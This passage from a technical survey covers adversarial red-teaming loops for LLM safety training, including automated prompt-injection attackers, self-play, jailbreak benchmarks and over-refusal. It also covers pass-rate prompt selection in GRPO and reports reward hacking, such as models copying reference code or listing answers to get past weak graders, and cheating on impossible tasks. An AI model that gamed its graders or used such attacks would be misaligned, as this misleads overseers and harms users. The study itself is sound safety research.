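5. The target trains on those of its own answers that scored well on both measures.

The last step differs from hard example mining in vision. An object detector can train on the regions it got wrong because their correct labels are already known. A prompt that drew a harmful answer has no good answer to copy, so the target model mostly learns from prompts it handled well. Its failures affect it indirectly, by steering the attacker towards prompts that are difficult for the target. In the last round, the team also sampled several answers per prompt, which could produce a good answer to a prompt the model usually failed.

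The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe:

| Round | Held-out prompts | Prompts from another dataset | Attacker's newest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.4% | 26.7% | n/a |
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.2% |

About 60% of the improvement on held-out prompts came in the first round, when the attacker had learnt only from the handwritten prompts. A model with so little safety training would probably have gained from almost any safety data. Adapting the attacker still seems to have mattered, since an attacker with fixed weights produced the weakest attacks and the least safe target.

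The reward model's scores also overstate the improvement, because the same model selected the training answers. Unsafe answers to the held-out prompts fell by 85% according to those scores, but by only 53% according to human raters, from 17.2% of answers to 8.0%.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because so few attacks still worked that they could hardly collect enough training data. A loop like this can run out of successful attacks because its attacker can't generate new kinds, even though the model still has many failures.

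### An endless pool and a biased search

Online hard example mining can score every candidate region in an image, but nobody can list all possible prompts, so a search for a model's failures can only test some of them. If the search finds no failures, the model may be safe, or the search may have been too weak to find them.

The number of failures found depends heavily on who or what searches for them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares human red-teamers with an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, at attacking GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. People succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Part of the gap arose because GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target and revise them before submitting one.

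One way to account for the searcher is to measure how long it takes to find a failure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research measured this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to block any continuation of a story in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors wrote examples with injuries that the classifier missed, first unaided, then with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The team added these examples, and automatic paraphrases of some of them, to the training data.

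After this training, finding a new miss took about twice as long, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. On ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. With so few misses at the start, even a large improvement would have been hard to detect.

The classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. That did little damage to a story generator, which can write another sentence, but an assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be close to useless.

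Daniel Ziegler later judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. It had hardly learnt the examples themselves. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the team's very strict one, it let through more than 99% of the held-out examples written with the tool, most of which did describe injuries. A colleague needed only about 40 minutes to get a blatant, gory injury past the strict version.

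He partly blamed the instructions. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while making sure the text still involved an injury, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a character hinting that someone had been killed the day before. He recommended rewarding contractors for finding blatant failures and retraining the classifier much more often, so that a trick stops working soon after contractors start to rely on it.

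Searching for responses that a judge labels "unsafe" also turns up safe responses that the judge mislabeled, much as mining hard negatives for retrieval turns up some correct answers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, describes a test in which the system prompt bans emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. Training on that "failure" would teach the model to avoid Chinese.

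### Training the attacker and the defender together

An attacker that trains against a fixed model tends to find one tactic and repeat it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that such an attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the model kept learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

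Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses self-play, in which one model takes both roles and learns from each by reinforcement learning. As the attacker, it rewrites a plain request to make it more likely to cause a mistake, and as the defender it answers the result. The control trained only the defender, on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions also included ordinary supervised examples to preserve conversational quality. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

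| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% |

Self-play did much better than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some in the style of a jailbreak. WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests for training. Self-play had no advantage on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online, and an advantage of 2 to 4 points on two other sets of jailbreaks. Practice at writing attacks may also have helped the model recognise them, so better training prompts may not explain the whole benefit.

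Separate models would avoid that overlap. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender side by side with no shared parameters. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a third model as evaluator and penalises the attacker when its attacks lack variety. Variety seems worth encouraging, since *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adversarial training stays brittle when the generated examples cover too few strategies.

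OpenAI has run the loop on a far larger scale. Its attacker model, GPT-Red, specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page or an email and meant to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. Wallace and colleagues trained it with roughly as much compute as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained it against many defenders at once. An attack that beat one defender often failed against another, which pushed the attacker to look for each model's particular weakness.

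Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. They ranked some of the attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area of use and the whole area of agentic coding, where the model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. Training on weaker attacks therefore gave substantial protection against stronger ones, although the same attacker wrote both. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a model on the stronger half, so training on the hardest attacks might have worked better.

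OpenAI also uses the loop for deployed products. After its internal automated red-teaming uncovered a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI shipped a retrained model for the agent in its Atlas browser and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

### Harmless look-alikes

A loop that collects only harmful prompts teaches a model to refuse more, and the cheapest way to learn that is to react to suspicious words. Suppose a model's probability of refusing is sigmoid(s), with

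s = −2 + a (if the request contains "kill") + b (if the target is a person)

Training on a request to kill a person raises a and b equally, because the request has both features. A request for a poem has neither, so training on poems changes neither weight. Only a prompt such as the one about killing a Python process lowers a and leaves b alone. With invented weights, the probability of refusing changes like this:

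| Request | Before training (a = b = 0.5) | Harmful prompts only (a = b = 2.5) | Look-alikes added (a = 0.5, b = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a person | 27% | 95% | 95% |
| Kill a Python process | 18% | 62% | 18% |
| Write a poem | 12% | 12% | 12% |

A test made up of ordinary requests would miss the damage in the middle column. Ge and colleagues measured helpfulness on ordinary questions, and on their own test it fell by only 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds. We can infer little from this about how helpful the model is on requests that merely sound dangerous.

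Liu and colleagues found that latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, can make a model refuse harmless prompts too. It almost eliminated harmful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, that share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

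Self-RedTeam guards against over-refusal by rewarding the attacker both when the defender answers a harmful request and when it refuses a harmless one. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make them sound dangerous. Even so, Llama answered only 53% of WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts after training with a version in which the models didn't reason privately before replying, compared with 94% after training with the full method.

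A simpler approach is to add existing look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that seem harmful, to the training data. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A tenth of the harmless prompts were look-alikes from OR-Bench.

Harmless look-alikes work better if they match the harmful prompts in the training set. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the harmless parts of those prompts and builds harmless requests around them. In one experiment on Llama 2, adding general instruction data sharply raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts. With the matched requests, the rate stayed much lower, the model still became safer, and the method needed far fewer harmless examples.

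### Do the fixes hold against other kinds of attack?

A model that resists the attacks used in its training can still fail almost completely against others. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of attack that were not used in training. One hijacks the model's written reasoning. In the other, X-Teaming, several language models plan a conversation and adapt it over many turns.

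In each round, ReSI attacks the current model with three automated methods, tries several ways of training on the successful attacks, and keeps the version with the largest safety gain. A version qualifies only if it follows instructions and answers harmless requests nearly as well as the original model did. If a version refuses too much, the next attempt also trains on harmless versions of the harmful prompts. The loop ended after one to three accepted rounds, when no new version qualified.

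The comparison includes A3, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and MAGIC, which trains an attacker against a defender. ReSI can use attacks from MAGIC and a training method from A3.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | X-Teaming attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | none | 85.2% | 100% | 96.0% |
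| Ministral | A3 | 20.4% | 95.6% | 90.4% |
| Ministral | MAGIC | 8.9% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Ministral | ReSI | 2.6% | 27.7% | 93.2% |
| Qwen | none | 11.1% | 80.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen | A3 | 4.6% | 64.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen | MAGIC | 0.4% | 17.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen | ReSI | 0.5% | 17.0% | 98.8% |

On Ministral, A3 stopped most of the WildJailbreak attacks but almost none of the X-Teaming ones. ReSI's fixes generalized much better. Across all four models in the study, ReSI cut X-Teaming's average success rate from 86.0% to 31.5%, and two of the models answered a larger share of harmless prompts. But it also lowered Ministral's scores by about five points on a test of graduate-level science and three on a test of general knowledge.

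ReSI changes the attacks, the training method, the data mixture and the number of rounds all at once, so it is hard to tell which change produced its results. On Qwen, MAGIC alone worked as well as ReSI against X-Teaming, but the attack on written reasoning succeeded 32% of the time after MAGIC and 4% after ReSI. Qwen also answered more harmless prompts after ReSI.

Other experiments show a narrower carry-over:

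- **Suffix attacks.** Ge and colleagues tried training on prompts with optimised suffixes. These broke the original model easily but lost much of their power after one round of safety training, and training on them brought only mediocre gains on prompts in natural language.
- **Conversations.** Self-RedTeam cut the success of an attack that keeps rewriting a single prompt by 39% to 51% on three Qwen models. X-Teaming's success rate only fell from between 76% and 88% to between 62% and 80%.
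- **Jailbreaks after training on prompt injections.** OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, those a user types into the chat. When Zheng and colleagues ran X-Teaming against GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in the family, it succeeded 56.7% of the time. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several turns.

The models and judges differ between these experiments, but protection fairly consistently extends to new wordings and settings more readily than to new attack methods.

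Even a type of attack held out of training is a weak test of a defence if nobody adapts the attack to that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) broke all 12 published defences they studied, using attackers who knew how each defence worked and had ample resources.

### When test cases become training cases

Benchmarks of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes are convenient training data, but training on a benchmark makes it a weaker test. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains on 250 "seemingly toxic" prompts from XSTest and also measures over-refusal on 250 such prompts from XSTest. The paper counts 550 prompts in XSTest, 300 of them toxic, which leaves only 250, so the training and test prompts must be the same. A high score could then mean that the model has learnt which requests are harmless, or that it has memorised those 250. The paper also uses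 four other over-refusal benchmarks, which are better evidence for the method.

Training and test data can overlap in less obvious ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) trains on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench's main collection of 80,000 and tests on OR-Bench's separate set of hard prompts. The prompts differ, but they come from the same project and probably share a style, so the result is a better guide to performance on OR-Bench than with real users. Testing on a second benchmark, PHTest, partly addresses this limitation. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) goes further by testing on held-out portions of four benchmarks and on a fifth, OKTest, to check performance on unfamiliar data.

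The same doubt applies to safety scores. Ge and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the prompts in Anthropic's test set, based on the reward model's scores. They point out that Llama 2-Chat's developers had trained it on the matching training set.

In a loop with an automated attacker, the same attacker often supplies both the training data and the test. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may have learnt patterns specific to that attacker, much as Redwood's classifier seems to have learnt patterns specific to the contractors. Wallace and colleagues therefore also replayed attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. Those people had written their attacks against older models, however, and could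 not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

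## Which prompts teach most when the model generates its own training data?

Red-teaming adds new prompts, but a developer with a large pool of existing ones still has to choose which to train on. In reinforcement learning, the model already answers each prompt several times, so keeping each prompt's difficulty score up to date takes little extra compute. That score is the pass rate, the share of the model's answers that the grader accepts.

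### When every answer gets the same grade

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method that Deng and colleagues studied, compares a group of n answers to the same prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on running GRPO at scale, gives the score that each answer receives:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 and a failing one 0, in a group of eight:

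| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | n/a |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | n/a | 0 |

If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the comparison teaches the model nothing. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one fail, is

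1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Pass rate p | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.01 |

A pass rate of 0.99 gives the same values as 0.01. With only two answers per prompt, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of a single reward. Larger groups flatten the peak, so with eight answers, all pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 work almost equally well.

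Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. The expected sum of squared advantages is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's pass rate. With the division, it is proportional to the chance that a group contains both passes and failures. Both versions favour prompts with pass rates near 0.5, but a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 keeps 57% of the maximum signal with the division and only 36% without it.

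*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) calls p(1 − p) the learnability of a question. The paper shows that, under some assumptions, learnability limits how much one training step can improve the model, and notes that GRPO's division removes this dependence.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument for middling prompts. It states that the distance between the current model and the best model allowed by the drift penalty, β, is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest when the pass rate, p, is 0.5. That bound is wrong, because at p = 0.5 and β = 1 it requires a distance of at least 0.125, but the paper's own exact formula gives 0.120. With a weaker penalty, the error grows and the exact distance peaks at a lower pass rate. At β = 0.1, the distance is 4.3 for a pass rate of 0.5 and 5.3 for 0.01,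 and it is largest at about 0.1. The model may therefore have more to learn from hard prompts than from middling ones, but eight answers to a hard prompt seldom include the success it needs to learn from.

### Filtering by pass rate

The simplest filter removes only the groups that provide no training signal. Dynamic sampling, one of four techniques in *DAPO*, keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with plain GRPO and 42 after several other changes. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score to 50, the largest gain from any single change in the comparison.

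The filter can discard a lot of generated text. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that the filter removed 60.7% of groups in one run. *DAPO* still reached a given score sooner with the filter than without it, partly because a few very long answers determined how long generation took.

Bae and colleagues tried narrower bands. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 answers per prompt and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

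| Prompts kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0 | 24.9 |
| Pass rate below 1 | 24.2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

The trend in the last five rows is convincing, but the second and third rows suggest a lot of noise. Removing prompts the model learns almost nothing from shouldn't lower the score by one or two points when removing both kinds raises it by one. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8.

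Filtering prompts by pass rate worked best when the pass rates were updated during training. When Bae and colleagues applied the 0.2 to 0.8 band once, using the starting model's pass rates, the average score was 26.3, no better than without a filter. Using a larger model's pass rates raised it to 28.4, and updating the pass rates during training raised it to 29.8. Training with the narrowest band passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but it could take longer overall because so few prompts qualified.

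Foster and colleagues rank prompts instead of setting a band. Before each step, they sample eight answers to each question in a pool usually four times the batch size, then train on the questions with the highest p(1 − p). Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this method reached the baseline's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and ended 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. In one set-up, each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so needing 2.5 times fewer steps would roughly halve the training time. The smallest gain came with GRPO, as their theory would predict, but that run also used a different model and dataset.

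### The case for the hardest prompts

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend the hardest prompts over middling ones. They estimated pass rates once, from five or ten answers by the starting model, and then ran GRPO on a tenth of the prompts. Each cell gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task and model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
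|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swapped objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

The headline gap of about 30 points is between training on the hardest prompts and training on the easiest. Training on the hardest tenth beats training on a random tenth by 1 to 5 points on GSM8K. The lead is larger on tracking swapped objects, but a tenth of that training set is only about 12 prompts. On a harder competition, training Qwen3-4B on the hardest tenth raised its score from 33.3% to 40.0%, or one more question out of 15.

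These results fit the mixed-group calculation better than the title suggests. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the hardest tenth of prompts produced mixed groups in 34% of training steps, a random tenth in 19% and the easiest tenth in 4%. Easy prompts soon reached a pass rate of 1, while the hardest ones rose to intermediate pass rates and stayed there longer. A developer who scores prompts only once should therefore choose somewhat harder ones than a developer who keeps rescoring them. The advice also assumes that the model can sometimes solve the hardest prompts, which is more likely for school mathematics than for research problems.

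Keeping prompts that the model almost never solves takes more compute than dropping them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for confining training to a narrow band of difficulty, and gives hard prompts more attempts. At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 64 answers contains both correct and incorrect ones 47% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of eight. *PVPO* (2025) describes having a larger model answer the prompts that the learner always fails, and adding the larger model's correct answer to the group.

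### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, a pass has meant a correct answer. A reward model, a judge of safety or an incomplete set of software tests will also pass some bad answers. Let q be the true success rate and f the share of bad answers that pass, and suppose that every good answer passes. The share of passing answers that are bad is then

f(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q))

| True success rate q | Bad share of passes, f = 0.02 | Bad share of passes, f = 0.10 |
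|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

On hard prompts, then, most rewards go to wrong answers that the grader passes by mistake. Keeping only mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures, doesn't remove these errors. If a prompt is impossible and the grader passes 2% of wrong answers (f = 0.02), 15% of groups of eight are mixed, and every pass in them is an error. GRPO also gives a lone pass in a group of eight an advantage of 2.65, the largest in the group.

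Whether wrong answers that pass do harm depends on whether the grading errors are random. Take 1,000 answers to a prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time (q = 0.01). Ten are right and pass, and about 20 of the 990 wrong ones pass too. If those 20 passed by chance, similar answers will usually fail next time, and training will make them less likely again. For this case, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that accuracy keeps rising as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones. But if the 20 share a trick that always passes, the trick earns the same reward as the right answer and starts out twice as common.

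Experiments suggest that training tolerates random grading errors well. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports peak unit-test scores of 0.892 when the grader passed 5% of bad programs and failed 5% of good ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. At 50%, where the grader is no better than a coin flip, the score was still 0.781, so most of the score doesn't depend on an informative grader.

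Systematic grading errors can do more harm than random ones. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that consistently failing certain good answers had much the same effect as random noise. Consistently passing certain bad answers could stop progress early or make performance collapse, depending on which bad answers passed, not how many.

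A pass-rate band protects only against random grading errors. If the grader passes wrong answers at a rate of f = 0.02, an impossible prompt would get three or more passes out of eight about once in 2,500 groups, so a filter that requires a pass rate of at least 0.3 would almost always reject it. But once half the model's answers use a trick that the grader accepts, the same prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and the filter selects it over most others.

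The false-pass rate can also change during training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that judges its own answers and drifts towards approving nearly everything. Without a correction, its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

### Do harder tasks lead to more reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast GPU code, gives an example that closely matches the calculation. A 7-billion-parameter model often couldn't write a working program, so it copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. The copies were probably the only answers to earn a reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplified them. Switching to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model helped, but that model still left the hardest part of some tasks to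 the existing library until the developers tightened the checks.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. The models had to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", but the grader only checked whether the output sorted the listed trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead of stating a rule. Across all models, this shortcut appeared 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. The team then trained two copies of a model. The copy trained with the weak grader increasingly relied on shortcuts, while the copy whose grader renamed the trains before checking the rule did not.

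Difficulty also seems to affect how models behave after training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden solution file and an exploitable bug in three puzzle games, each with five difficulty levels. Cheating increased with difficulty for most of the five models and most games, though each combination had only ten runs.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a possible internal cause of cheating. They extracted a direction in three models' activations that tracks how badly a task is going, and found that it rises before a model cheats on very hard or impossible coding tasks. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in a Qwen model, but subtracting more made the model read failed tests as passes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was about as high in honest failures as in cheating, so in that model it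 may only indicate failure.

Models don't always cheat more on harder tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports less cheating on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set, apparently because the cheat was harder to carry out. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) suggests that cheating depends on whether the loophole is easier to find than the solution. Making the loophole harder to use slowed its spread during training, but the models eventually exploited it almost every time.

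A rising pass rate on a hard prompt could thus mean that the model has learnt the task or that it has found a loophole. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards and answers seen in training are generally not enough to tell which. They audit some of the answers with a more reliable check and use the results to correct the updates. The false-pass calculation suggests concentrating these audits on passes from prompts the model used to fail.

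### Prompts that a model always refuses

For a harmful prompt, the pass rate is the share of answers that a safety judge accepts. If a model refuses 99% of the time, only 8% of its groups of eight answers contain both safe and unsafe ones, so GRPO provides little training signal on most of the prompts a safety team has collected. Prompts that the model always answers harmfully are just as uninformative, and they matter more. In a preliminary study in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

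Replacing the yes-or-no judgement with a continuous score creates a different problem. Suppose seven harmful answers score 0.10 for safety and an eighth, equally harmful, scores 0.12. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single safe answer would get among seven unsafe ones. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would likewise magnify trivial differences in wording among eight refusals.

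Safety judges also make more errors than the 2% in the example above. In Kumar and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini passed about 12% of the harmful answers. The sample contained equal numbers of passes and fails, so the rate in ordinary use will differ. If a judge passes 12% of harmful answers, 92% of the passing answers to a prompt with a true success rate of 0.01 would be harmful, and training on them could teach the model to disguise harm.

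Chen and colleagues add a supervised term that trains the model on a safe reference answer to every harmful prompt, so even an all-unsafe group gives it something to learn. Their method, Beacon, also trains on harmless prompts with a reward that requires usefulness as well as safety, and limits drift on those prompts. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
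|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| ThinkSafe (supervised training only) | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Beacon takes its reference answers from ThinkSafe's data, and supervised training on that data accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. The harmless prompts prevented a large rise in over-refusal. With the reference answers but without the special treatment of harmless prompts, the model refused 14.4% of XSTest prompts.

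The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes dropping uninformative prompts before training Qwen3-4B. The developers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt from WildJailbreak and removed every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 prompts for the mode in which the model reasons before answering and 6,700 for the mode without reasoning.

The choice of reward then greatly changed how often the model refused. In the mode without reasoning, a model rewarded only for safety refused 96.6% of requests, and judges rated 99.7% to 100% of its answers safe. If that refusal rate covers the whole test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. Also rewarding helpfulness and penalising refusals cut the refusal rate to 5.3%. One judge rated 98.1% of the resulting model's answers safe, but another rated only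 86.5% safe, so the model may have given more harmful answers than the first judge detected.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also recommends adding harmless and ambiguous prompts. These make up for some of the missing signal because a cautious model answers some of them and refuses others. Dropping the prompts that a model always refuses is also risky. The Qwen3Guard filter ran once, before training, so if the helpfulness reward had weakened the model's refusals to those prompts, the training data could no longer have corrected the change. Occasionally sampling new answers to the dropped prompts would reveal this, and any prompts that the model now refuses only some of the time could go back into training.
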